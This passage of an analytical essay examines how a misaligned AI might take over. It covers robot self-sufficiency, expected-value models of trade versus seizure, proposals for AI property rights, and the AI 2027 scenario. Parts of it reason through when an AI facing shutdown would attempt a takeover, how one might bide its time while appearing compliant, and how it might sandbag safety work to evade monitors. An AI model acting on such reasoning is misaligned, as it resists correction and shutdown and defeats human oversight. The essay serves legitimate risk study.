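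The team concluded that even all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. It considered extinction through disease plausible, but only if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, though much stronger greenhouse gases could if an AI secretly arranged their production on an industrial scale. Each scenario would be immensely difficult, and an AI would need to meet four conditions:

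1. It has the goal of causing extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade people to help, and can hide its actions for long enough.
4. It can carry on without people to support it, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

Vermeer's team thought an AI would have to meet all four conditions to cause extinction, but that somebody could plausibly create one that did, perhaps by accident. The fourth condition supports Heninger's argument. But extinction is a much harder goal than control, and an AI that aimed only for control would not need to meet the first or fourth condition.

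### Disabling, ruling and replacing a society

An AI could disable a society, rule it through human workers, or replace those workers altogether. People discussing fast takeovers often treat these outcomes as one event, although the outcomes require very different amounts of equipment.

Disabling a society means stopping its power, communications or government from working. Hackers or weapons can do this within hours, without building or repairing anything. But an AI that shut down the grid it runs on would lose its own electricity, and engineers might restore the supply by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015.

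An AI that rules through human workers makes the decisions while people go on running the power stations and mines. Human conquerors have often set up this kind of rule quickly. Germany invaded Denmark on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government gave in within hours. Danish officials, police and engineers kept the country running under German control for more than three years. In August 1943, after a wave of strikes and sabotage, the government refused German demands and stopped functioning. Germany could use its army to enforce orders, and an AI would need some comparable way to make people obey.

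Replacing the workers means the AI and its machines do everything themselves. Only this possibility requires self-sufficiency, so Heninger's argument does not rule out the other two. It shows that an AI that needs people has a strong reason to keep enough of them alive and working.

Dependence on workers also weakens an AI's rule, because they can strike, as the Danes did. If strikes could still force the AI to give up power, its takeover wouldn't be complete. An AI in that position would probably try to need fewer workers and to keep the rest from organising.

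### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a way to tell when AI no longer needs people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if, together with their machines, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

Besides keeping its existing computers working, such a population would need robots to repair the grid and the buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build new power stations. It might grow at first by making its own software more efficient, but those gains would run out. Over longer periods it would also have to find new materials and protect itself from dangers such as solar storms.

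Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would then delay them by more than a couple of years. But she accepts that an AI could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

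In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three levels of automation. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can produce anything at all without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when the work would go better with no people involved, as already happens in chess. Farming hasn't reached even adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters still need people to operate them.

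A self-sufficient AI must be at least adequate at everything that goes into making and running AI. It could start out far less productive than the human economy and still survive.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gave a median of 50 years. He put the chance that it happens within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

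Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects they needed more repairs and human help than their modest profits could pay for.

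Lee and Cotra disagree about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are a large part of the problem, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks the robots mainly lack good enough AI, as self-driving cars did, and that better AI could do much more with existing bodies.

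Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, also argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots' bodies aren't the main obstacle. He points out that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples show that a skilled operator can do a lot with a crude hand, though most operators could ask someone with two good hands for help when they got stuck.

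Tesla's experience in 2026 suggests that robots' hands and AI are both still a problem. By September, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week, but their hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the AI handled unfamiliar tasks poorly, according to Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). A month later, Musk delayed customer deliveries to late 2027 and blamed hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026).

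Lee's other main worry about robot bodies is durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot might need to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. No business would buy a robot like that, but an AI trying to survive doesn't need to make a profit. Frequent breakdowns would stop it only if repairing and replacing the robots took more work than the robots could do.

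Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs because chip factories can't meet demand, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies badly want more chip factories, but suspects that they have already automated most of the routine work.

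Cotra's first answer seems stronger than her second. An AI that had helped run a chip factory for years would know most of what its engineers know. An AI that had to learn by trial and error after the engineers were gone would use up chips it couldn't yet replace.

The last disagreement is about how many people an AI would still need. Lee expects that at least a decade before robots can replace people, AI will be able to run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggested that such a society might need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are so scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that its robots can't.

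Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to estimate the number carefully and track it over time, because it affects how a takeover could happen. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers has to control a society, while one that needs a thousand could manage with a small group it had coerced or won over.

### How many robots there are

Factories used about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The total had more than doubled in seven years. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Most of these machines are arms that do one job in one place, so they can't repair a power line.

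Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

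Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for China alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 worldwide, 432% more than a year earlier. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a different Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments above 40,000. The groups may define humanoids differently, and the Chinese ones have an interest in high numbers.

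Few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps an AI running. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, education, research and data collection. Another 19% worked as guides or in shops. About 4,000 went into manufacturing (13%) or warehouses (5%).

Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly quadrupled in a year, so that sign has partly appeared. The growth will be much stronger evidence against his view if factories start buying most of the robots.

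### How fast a robot workforce could grow

If output keeps doubling at a steady rate, the total number of robots built after n doubling periods is

F × (2^n − 1)

where F is the output in the first period. Suppose manufacturers start by making 20,000 robots a year. They would reach a total of 10 million in about nine years if output doubled every year, and in about five years if it doubled every six months.

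Output is now higher than that. Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 for one quarter is equivalent to 64,000 a year. The table starts from there.

| Total built | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 7.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 100 million | 10.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 billion | 13.9 years | 7.5 years |

The disagreement over current shipments hardly matters compared with the doubling time. If the true figure were twice as high, manufacturers would reach each total one doubling time sooner, which is at most a year.

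A robot that worked almost around the clock would put in about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week, so 10 million robots as skilled as people could in principle replace about 40 million workers. That is in the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI now depends on. But robots wear out. If each one lasted only one doubling period, about half of those ever built would be working at any time, so reaching 10 million working robots would take one more doubling.

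Growth will also run into shortages of parts. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, small precision gearboxes that let a fast, weak motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other industry uses any. Humanoid output would reach that limit after three more doublings. More dexterous hands would need even more reducers. Suppliers can expand, because reducers are much easier to make than chips, but new factories take time to build and staff. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's largest factories.

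Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million. Doubling today's output every six months would give about 16 million a year by then, so the faster column in the table is probably too optimistic beyond the first few years.

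Wars give some idea of how much urgency can speed up production. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and that robots don't help to build more robots. An AI in charge might manage the expansion better and use robots to build more robots.

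### The industrial explosion

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when AI manages industrial expansion and robots help. They argue that physical production could accelerate its own growth, much as AI research might, and they divide the process into three stages.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | Possible speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's instructions | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
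| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that make more robots and factories | The stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that copy themselves | Doubling in days or weeks |

An AI could start the first stage as soon as it ruled through human workers, without waiting for better robots. But a tenfold rise would need workers who cooperated willingly and well.

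Binder's calculations support the estimate for robot factories. He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and the machines and buildings each one owns. He used them to work out how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers and put nearly all its output into expanding. It could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy can't do this because extra factories are of little use without people to staff them.

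Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time after AI learned to do all human work, because the economy has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Binder accepts the common objection that some tasks may resist automation, but says this matters less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could move from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is reasonable while there are people to do the work, but not for an AI that has got rid of them, because one essential task that no machine could do would halt the whole economy.

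### Biological and nanoscale shortcuts

Machines that copied themselves in days would change all these estimates. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small self-copying machines partly based on biology. She finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

Living things are the best evidence that self-copying machines are possible. Bacteria can copy themselves within hours from common elements, without a worldwide supply chain. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay pointed out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and suggested that an AI could use similarly fast-growing creatures as its first workforce, to build ordinary mines and factories.

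With enough food, one kilogram of flies that doubled every two days would outweigh humanity in about 11 weeks. The flies would run out of food long before then, so somebody would have to grow more. Nobody has made an organism that can do factory work, and being able to reproduce doesn't bring flies any closer to making chips.

Evidence for microscopic machines that aren't alive is weaker still. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described robots that would build things atom by atom. Lee notes that a major scientific review in 2006 found that the feasibility of this approach "cannot be reliably predicted", and in 2023 he found no meaningful progress since then. The closest thing to a working nanoscale industry is chipmaking, which depends on some of the world's largest and most expensive factories. A superintelligent AI might find an easier way, but it would need people or robots to run the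 experiments required to develop it.

Without such a shortcut, an AI that began its takeover with today's robots would probably need at least four years to replace its human workers, and would have to keep them working until then. It would need less time if people had already built millions of capable robots for their own purposes.

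## Whether an AI would gain by breaking the law

An AI that still needed human workers could force them to obey, as Germany did in occupied Denmark, or it could pay them and leave the rest of society as it is. Similarly, a skilled safe-cracker might have a fair chance of robbing a bank, but he would probably earn more over a lifetime by fitting locks. Institutions protect resources partly by making theft less rewarding than lawful work, so an AI that could attempt a takeover might not think it worth trying.

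### Comparing trade with seizure

Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's example of a harmless-sounding goal that could use up unlimited resources. It can earn resources worth 10 a year by lawful trade, and it values each year's income at 90% of the year before. This 0.9 is its discount factor. All its trade, now and in the future, is then worth

10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100

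Suppose also that seizing control of everything would be worth 300, and that an AI that tries and fails gets nothing. An attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth 60 on average, so the AI does better by trading. At 50% an attempt is worth 150, so the AI does better by seizing control. The two options are equal when the chance of success is one in three.

Institutions lower the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI has to get past several independent guards, such as a bank's fraud team and an army's commanders, and has an 80% chance of getting past each one. Its chance of getting past all of them is 51% with three guards and just under a third with five, at which point trade becomes the better choice.

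Greater capability raises the chance again. If the AI has a 90% chance of succeeding against each guard, it has a 59% chance of succeeding against all five, and people would need eleven guards to make trade the better choice for it. A fairly small gain in the AI's capability can therefore cancel out a large increase in the number of guards.

Institutions also affect how much an AI would gain from trade or seizure. Courts that enforce contracts make trade more valuable, and a war that destroyed factories would leave less to seize.

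The comparison assumes an AI that weighs its options and judges its chances well. A reckless or overconfident AI might attempt a takeover even when trade would serve it better.

### The case that AIs would respect property

In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compared living among very capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care whether the locals will respect their property. Hanson thought people could live comfortably on their savings if the robots applied the same law to people as to each other.

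Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs would have little reason to rob people. If they were much better than people at earning money, they would soon own most things lawfully, and a war for the rest would be risky and expensive. He also points out that societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry about being next. AIs become obsolete too, so current models might have reason to support rules that protect them from their successors.

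In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the rest of America doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to allow it, and they would win any civil war that followed. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. People would stop working and investing, and the economy would collapse. He argues that AIs with property of their own would leave people's property alone for the same reason, even if human labour had become worthless.

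But the other states would gain little from robbing Alaska. A trillion dollars is less than 1% of American wealth, or about $3,000 for each person outside Alaska. People now own almost everything, so AIs that robbed them soon would gain far more in proportion. The comparison fits better in Barnett's future, where AIs already own most things.

Assadi also cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. By 1921 large-scale industry was producing about a fifth of what it had before the First World War, although the civil war caused much of the damage. Lenin then brought back some private trade. The episode shows how badly a general attack on property can damage an economy, but the prospect of such damage didn't deter the Bolsheviks. Lenin had predicted that socialism would make Russia the greatest state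 in the world within six months. His party also stayed in power for seventy years, so a seizure can do this much damage and still succeed as a takeover.

### Whether AIs could protect only each other

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an article on their book's website. They think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours keep trading with him. AIs might not even need reputations if they could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI they all trusted to represent them. People couldn't join such an arrangement, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

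History gives this reply some support. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokee off their land, and Georgia gave much of it to white settlers by lottery. Courts upheld the winners' titles, and white Georgians kept investing. Assadi argues that the removal was a damaging mistake, because other tribes trusted American offers less and the wars with them got worse. But the damage fell far short of an economic collapse. A society can rob one group and keep property secure for everyone else, as long as everyone agrees who belongs to the group.

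Confiscating human property would be harder if AIs held shares in the same companies as people and kept their money in the same banks, because it would damage many of the AIs' own investments. The AIs would also have to agree on what counted as human property, and an AI that had invested heavily in human businesses would favor a different definition from one that hadn't.

Assadi expects this kind of mixing if AI develops gradually. He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs can easily agree to protect only each other. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion through software alone at 5–10%. That looks low now that METR has found AI progress at Anthropic speeding up.

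He also doubts that AIs could read each other's minds reliably, since neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them. If several AIs built a new one together, one of them might hide a back door in it. But many copies of a single model might already share goals and have no need to inspect each other. A handful of companies make the most capable models, so there may be far too few independent AIs for the argument about property to hold.

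Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions. They predict that people would end up in charge, though they can't say when or how. They may well be right about the distant future, but a prediction without a date is weak evidence for a takeover within months, because property rules could restrain AIs for decades before failing.

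For now they restrain AIs very little, because no major legal system lets an AI own anything.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe people and misaligned AIs as two players in a game. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. People can attack, for example, by switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals, while the AI attacks by trying to disempower people permanently.

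| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 if it attacks and 3,000 if it doesn't. If people attack, its payoff is 1,000 if it attacks too and 0 if it doesn't. The AI therefore does better by attacking whatever people do, and people face the same payoffs. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

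Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. This ranking assumes that a successful attacker gains a lot, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. The AI also has to be moderately powerful, because people could simply control a weaker one, and a much stronger one could win without serious risk.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off. Promising not to delete it might not help either. Suppose an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, and people exploit the AI without deleting it. To keep it obedient, they would have to let it have more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. But they would also want more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Together the two sides would need more than 4,000, and there is only 3,999 to share.

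Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them or their property, as companies can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time it could use for any purpose. If each side gains 3 from every bargain, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 of them, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

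This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein note that including it would generally just raise the number of bargains needed, but if the AI discounts too steeply, no number is enough. With a discount factor of d for each bargain, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which is enough only if d is above 0.9994. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would need at least 176 bargains a year, or about one every two days. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that trade has to be valuable soon as well as in total.

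Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, an AI might attack because it expects people to attack first. Suppose it thinks they will do so with probability q, and that peaceful trade is worth V. It does better by trading if

(1 − q)V > (1 − q) × 5,000 + q × 1,000

The AI trades only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below 50% when V is 6,000, or below 83% when V is 10,000. Officers deciding whether to join a coup have a similar problem. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

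Another of their examples shows that a bargain could keep the peace and still transfer most of the world's resources to AIs. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from the war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. But today people own nearly everything. If an AI with those odds owned only 5%, it would do better by fighting unless people gave it another 35% or it expected to earn that much through trade. If its chance of winning rose to 90%, it would want at least 72%.

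The proposal also requires people to have something worth buying. An AI short of chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for something better. An AI short of electricity might want the electricity that people use. Assadi's argument avoids this problem because it relies on AIs' fear of each other, not on the value of human work. But it requires many independent AIs, whereas Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player and think the first highly capable AI might really act as a single player.

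Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it get rich. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and an AI with property would have something to lose if it broke those rules. They think that if rights make any difference, they would probably reduce the danger. This conclusion depends on their assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. If a moderately powerful AI would probably have stayed peaceful without rights, giving it money and legal protection could do more harm than good.

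### Gans's AI that fears its successor

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that an AI planning a takeover could have good reason not to start by building a more powerful AI to help it.

Gans models an economy without law, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. Such an AI would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI that switched it on. It would then take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It can still use specialised research AIs, because they don't gain power themselves and won't build a power-seeking AI, which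 would take their resources too.

An AI that can't guarantee its helper's goals has the same problem as a person building the first AI. This would deter many takeovers if the assumptions held, but both are doubtful. Gans accepts that an AI might improve itself while keeping its original goals, in which case his model again allows it to take everything. A superintelligent AI might also be better than people at giving its helper the right goals. With the figures used earlier, it would gain by building a helper with more than a one-in-three chance of winning everything and handing it over.

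An AI could also attempt a takeover without first building a more powerful AI. And AIs don't decide by themselves whether to build more powerful ones. If an AI refused to work on its successor, its developer could use people or other models instead.

### Thompson's four cases

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI cared nothing for people but wanted something they produce, such as zinc for paperclips. He first gives people a strong position, then weakens it.

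| People's position | What the AI does | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish the AI for theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing it costs people less than putting up with the theft |
| They can't punish it but can move to another AI's territory | Takes a limited share each year | The AI is patient |
| They can't punish it or leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient |
| They face an AI that gets only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc they haven't yet made | The AI is fairly patient |

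The second and third cases use the same calculation. Suppose the AI can take 100 in the first year and 10 in each later year, because people flee or stop producing much. If it limits itself to 40 a year, they stay and keep working. It does better by limiting itself if its discount factor is at least

(100 − 40) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.67

The third case draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a secure ruler has a reason to keep his subjects productive, because he will tax them for years.

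In the fourth case, which comes from a study of bandits in west central Africa, people produce only enough to live on, so the AI finds almost nothing to steal. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it. If it isn't patient enough to do that, it ignores them. This assumes that the AI can't force them to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it cares only about the near future. This is more encouraging about how an AI might treat people than about whether it would take control, because an AI that taxes people who can neither resist nor leave has already taken over. Only the case where people can punish the AI is about deterring a takeover, and there people ignore any theft that would harm them less than punishing it would. An AI could exploit this by taking a little at a time.

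Under Olson's theory, a takeover may even be more attractive, because an AI that kept the economy running would gain more than one that plundered it. If careful rule raised the value of control from 300 to 600 in the earlier example, a 17% chance of success would be enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

Thompson also warns against training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make them safer. In the zinc example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 would value stealing everything at once at 110 and taking 40 a year at only 80. But a short-sighted AI would have little reason to spend years preparing a takeover. It would be more likely to take whatever was within reach, which is less dangerous unless that includes an army or a power grid.

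He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because software doesn't age. But its developer may not keep it in use for long. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after releasing it.

### Why an AI might act early on poor odds

An AI that expects its developer to replace it has less to lose by attempting a takeover. Suppose the AI in the first example might be shut down in any year, which would end its trade. A successful seizure would still be worth 300, because nobody could shut the AI down afterwards.

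| Chance of shutdown each year | Value of lawful trade | Chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 33% |
| 10% | 53 | 18% |
| 25% | 31 | 10% |
| 50% | 18 | 6% |
| 90% | 11 | 4% |

An AI with a 50% chance of being shut down each year would gain by attempting a takeover that had a 7% chance of success. It couldn't improve its odds by waiting ten years, since it would almost certainly have been shut down by then.

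Even these figures apply only if the AI can keep what it earns, which the law doesn't currently allow. An AI whose goals partly match its owner's still gets some of what it wants by working normally. But an AI that gets nothing that way would gain by breaking the law, however small its chance of success.

Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models tried to prevent people from changing their goals. The tests used artificial situations and don't show that a model would risk everything on a takeover, but they do suggest that developers shouldn't assume an AI will accept being replaced.

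A hurried attempt would probably fail, and people would then be more alert to the next one. However, many AIs could be in the same position. If ten of them each made an independent attempt with a 7% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 52%. The risk would be lower if people tightened security everywhere after the first failure.

The power to switch an AI off reduces its chance of success, but the threat of shutdown also makes peaceful work less valuable to it. In the table, a 50% yearly chance of shutdown deters an attempt only if the AI's chance of success is below 6%. A misaligned AI has both a reason and an opportunity to act if its developer often replaces its models but guards them badly.

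Developers could reduce the pressure by making replacement less final. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. This promise might matter to an AI that wants to survive, but it would do little for one that wants to make paperclips, because it can't make them while its weights are in storage.

An AI that doesn't expect to be replaced may have an incentive to wait before attempting a takeover. Suppose its chance of success is 20% now but will rise to 50% in three years. Seizing control now is worth 60, and trading forever is worth 100. If it trades for three years and then attempts a takeover, it gets about 27 from trade and 109 from the later attempt, or 136 in total. During those three years, it would behave like an AI that meant to keep trading.

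## Slow preparation, growing dependence and a fast last step

An AI that waits three years before attempting a takeover may face weaker safeguards than if it had acted immediately. Banks, ministries and armies will probably keep giving AI systems more of their work during that time, as long as the systems do it well. An AI that already approves a bank's payments, for example, wouldn't need to steal a password to move the bank's money.

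The most serious reply to the institutional objection is that an AI could get most of what it needs lawfully, from owners who want it to have access, and break the rules openly only in the last few days. People who make the objection usually picture guards keeping an intruder out.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how this might happen. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. The story is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of its research. It splits into two endings in October 2027, and the table covers the one that leads to a takeover.

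| Date in the story | Who gives the AI access | Which protection fails | Assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | OpenBrain sets thousands of AI researchers to work | Company security, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2 | AI software improves three, then four times as fast as it would with people alone |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity | Monitoring, because the older AI that checks Agent-4 can't keep up with it | A year of software progress every week |
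| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Oversight | Agent-4 has 300,000 copies, each thinking about 60 times as fast as a person |
| November and December 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more independence, then senior politicians and officers start taking its advice | Monitoring again, because Agent-5 designed much of the system that watches it | AI far surpasses people at everything by December |
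| 2028 | The armed forces adopt it, and governments waive rules for its factories | Human approval of military decisions, and permits | A million new robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | America and China replace their AIs with one they trust | International inspection, because the two AIs have secretly made a deal | The new AI replaces both within the year |
| 2030 | Governments let the factories spread into inhabited areas | Nobody can resist any longer | Three months of expansion, then most people die within hours |

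Agent-4 is the first of these models to deliberately work against its developer. It does most of its research well but holds back on safety work that might expose it. An older model detects that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause.

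So the guards in the story notice in time, as the institutional objection requires. Officials had already agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. The committee would have stopped if two members had voted the other way, but it carries on because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese project is only two months behind.

Agent-5 then gains power mostly by giving good advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't assume that it can talk anyone into anything. They think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe of the later steps, since few lobbyists could persuade generals to take people out of military decisions. In the story, though, the generals agree largely because they fear China.

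By December 2027 Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it waits because people might still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-4 had been working against OpenBrain since about September, so the takeover itself takes roughly four months. The AI then mostly follows the rules for two and a half years until the final seizure, which takes hours.

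### How believable the dates are

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted their story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. A story with many uncertain steps is usually unlikely as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Other routes could lead to the same result, though, so a takeover may be more likely than this particular story.

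AI 2027 says the events it describes for 2027 could happen up to about five times slower or faster. In its scenario, AI takes nine months to get from superhuman coding in March to superintelligence in December. At a fifth of that speed it would take 45 months, until December 2030. The 2028 American presidential election would fall within that period, and voters could elect a candidate who promised to stop the project. At five times the speed it would take less than two months, which would leave a committee little time to meet.

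Robot production in the story seems to grow too fast. It reaches a million a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. If the robots were all humanoids, manufacturers would have to double their late 2026 output a little faster than every four months to reach that rate, instead of about every six. But people in the story lose control before the robots exist, so slower production would delay the final seizure without preventing the takeover.

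In the other ending, the committee slows down and the AIs do what people want. In an interview with Lawfare, the authors point out that the committee then holds the power, because its members choose the AIs' goals. A society can therefore stop an AI takeover and still leave a handful of people in control of everything.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on an AI far more capable than any person. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Coefficient Giving co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could also take over if there were enough of them.

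Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose training takes 10^30 operations, and a copy that works at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years. It could also run about 317 million copies for one year.

Karnofsky estimated that a human-level AI first built around 2036 could run as several hundred million copies. That is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves, and equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and do research on running more copies on each chip.

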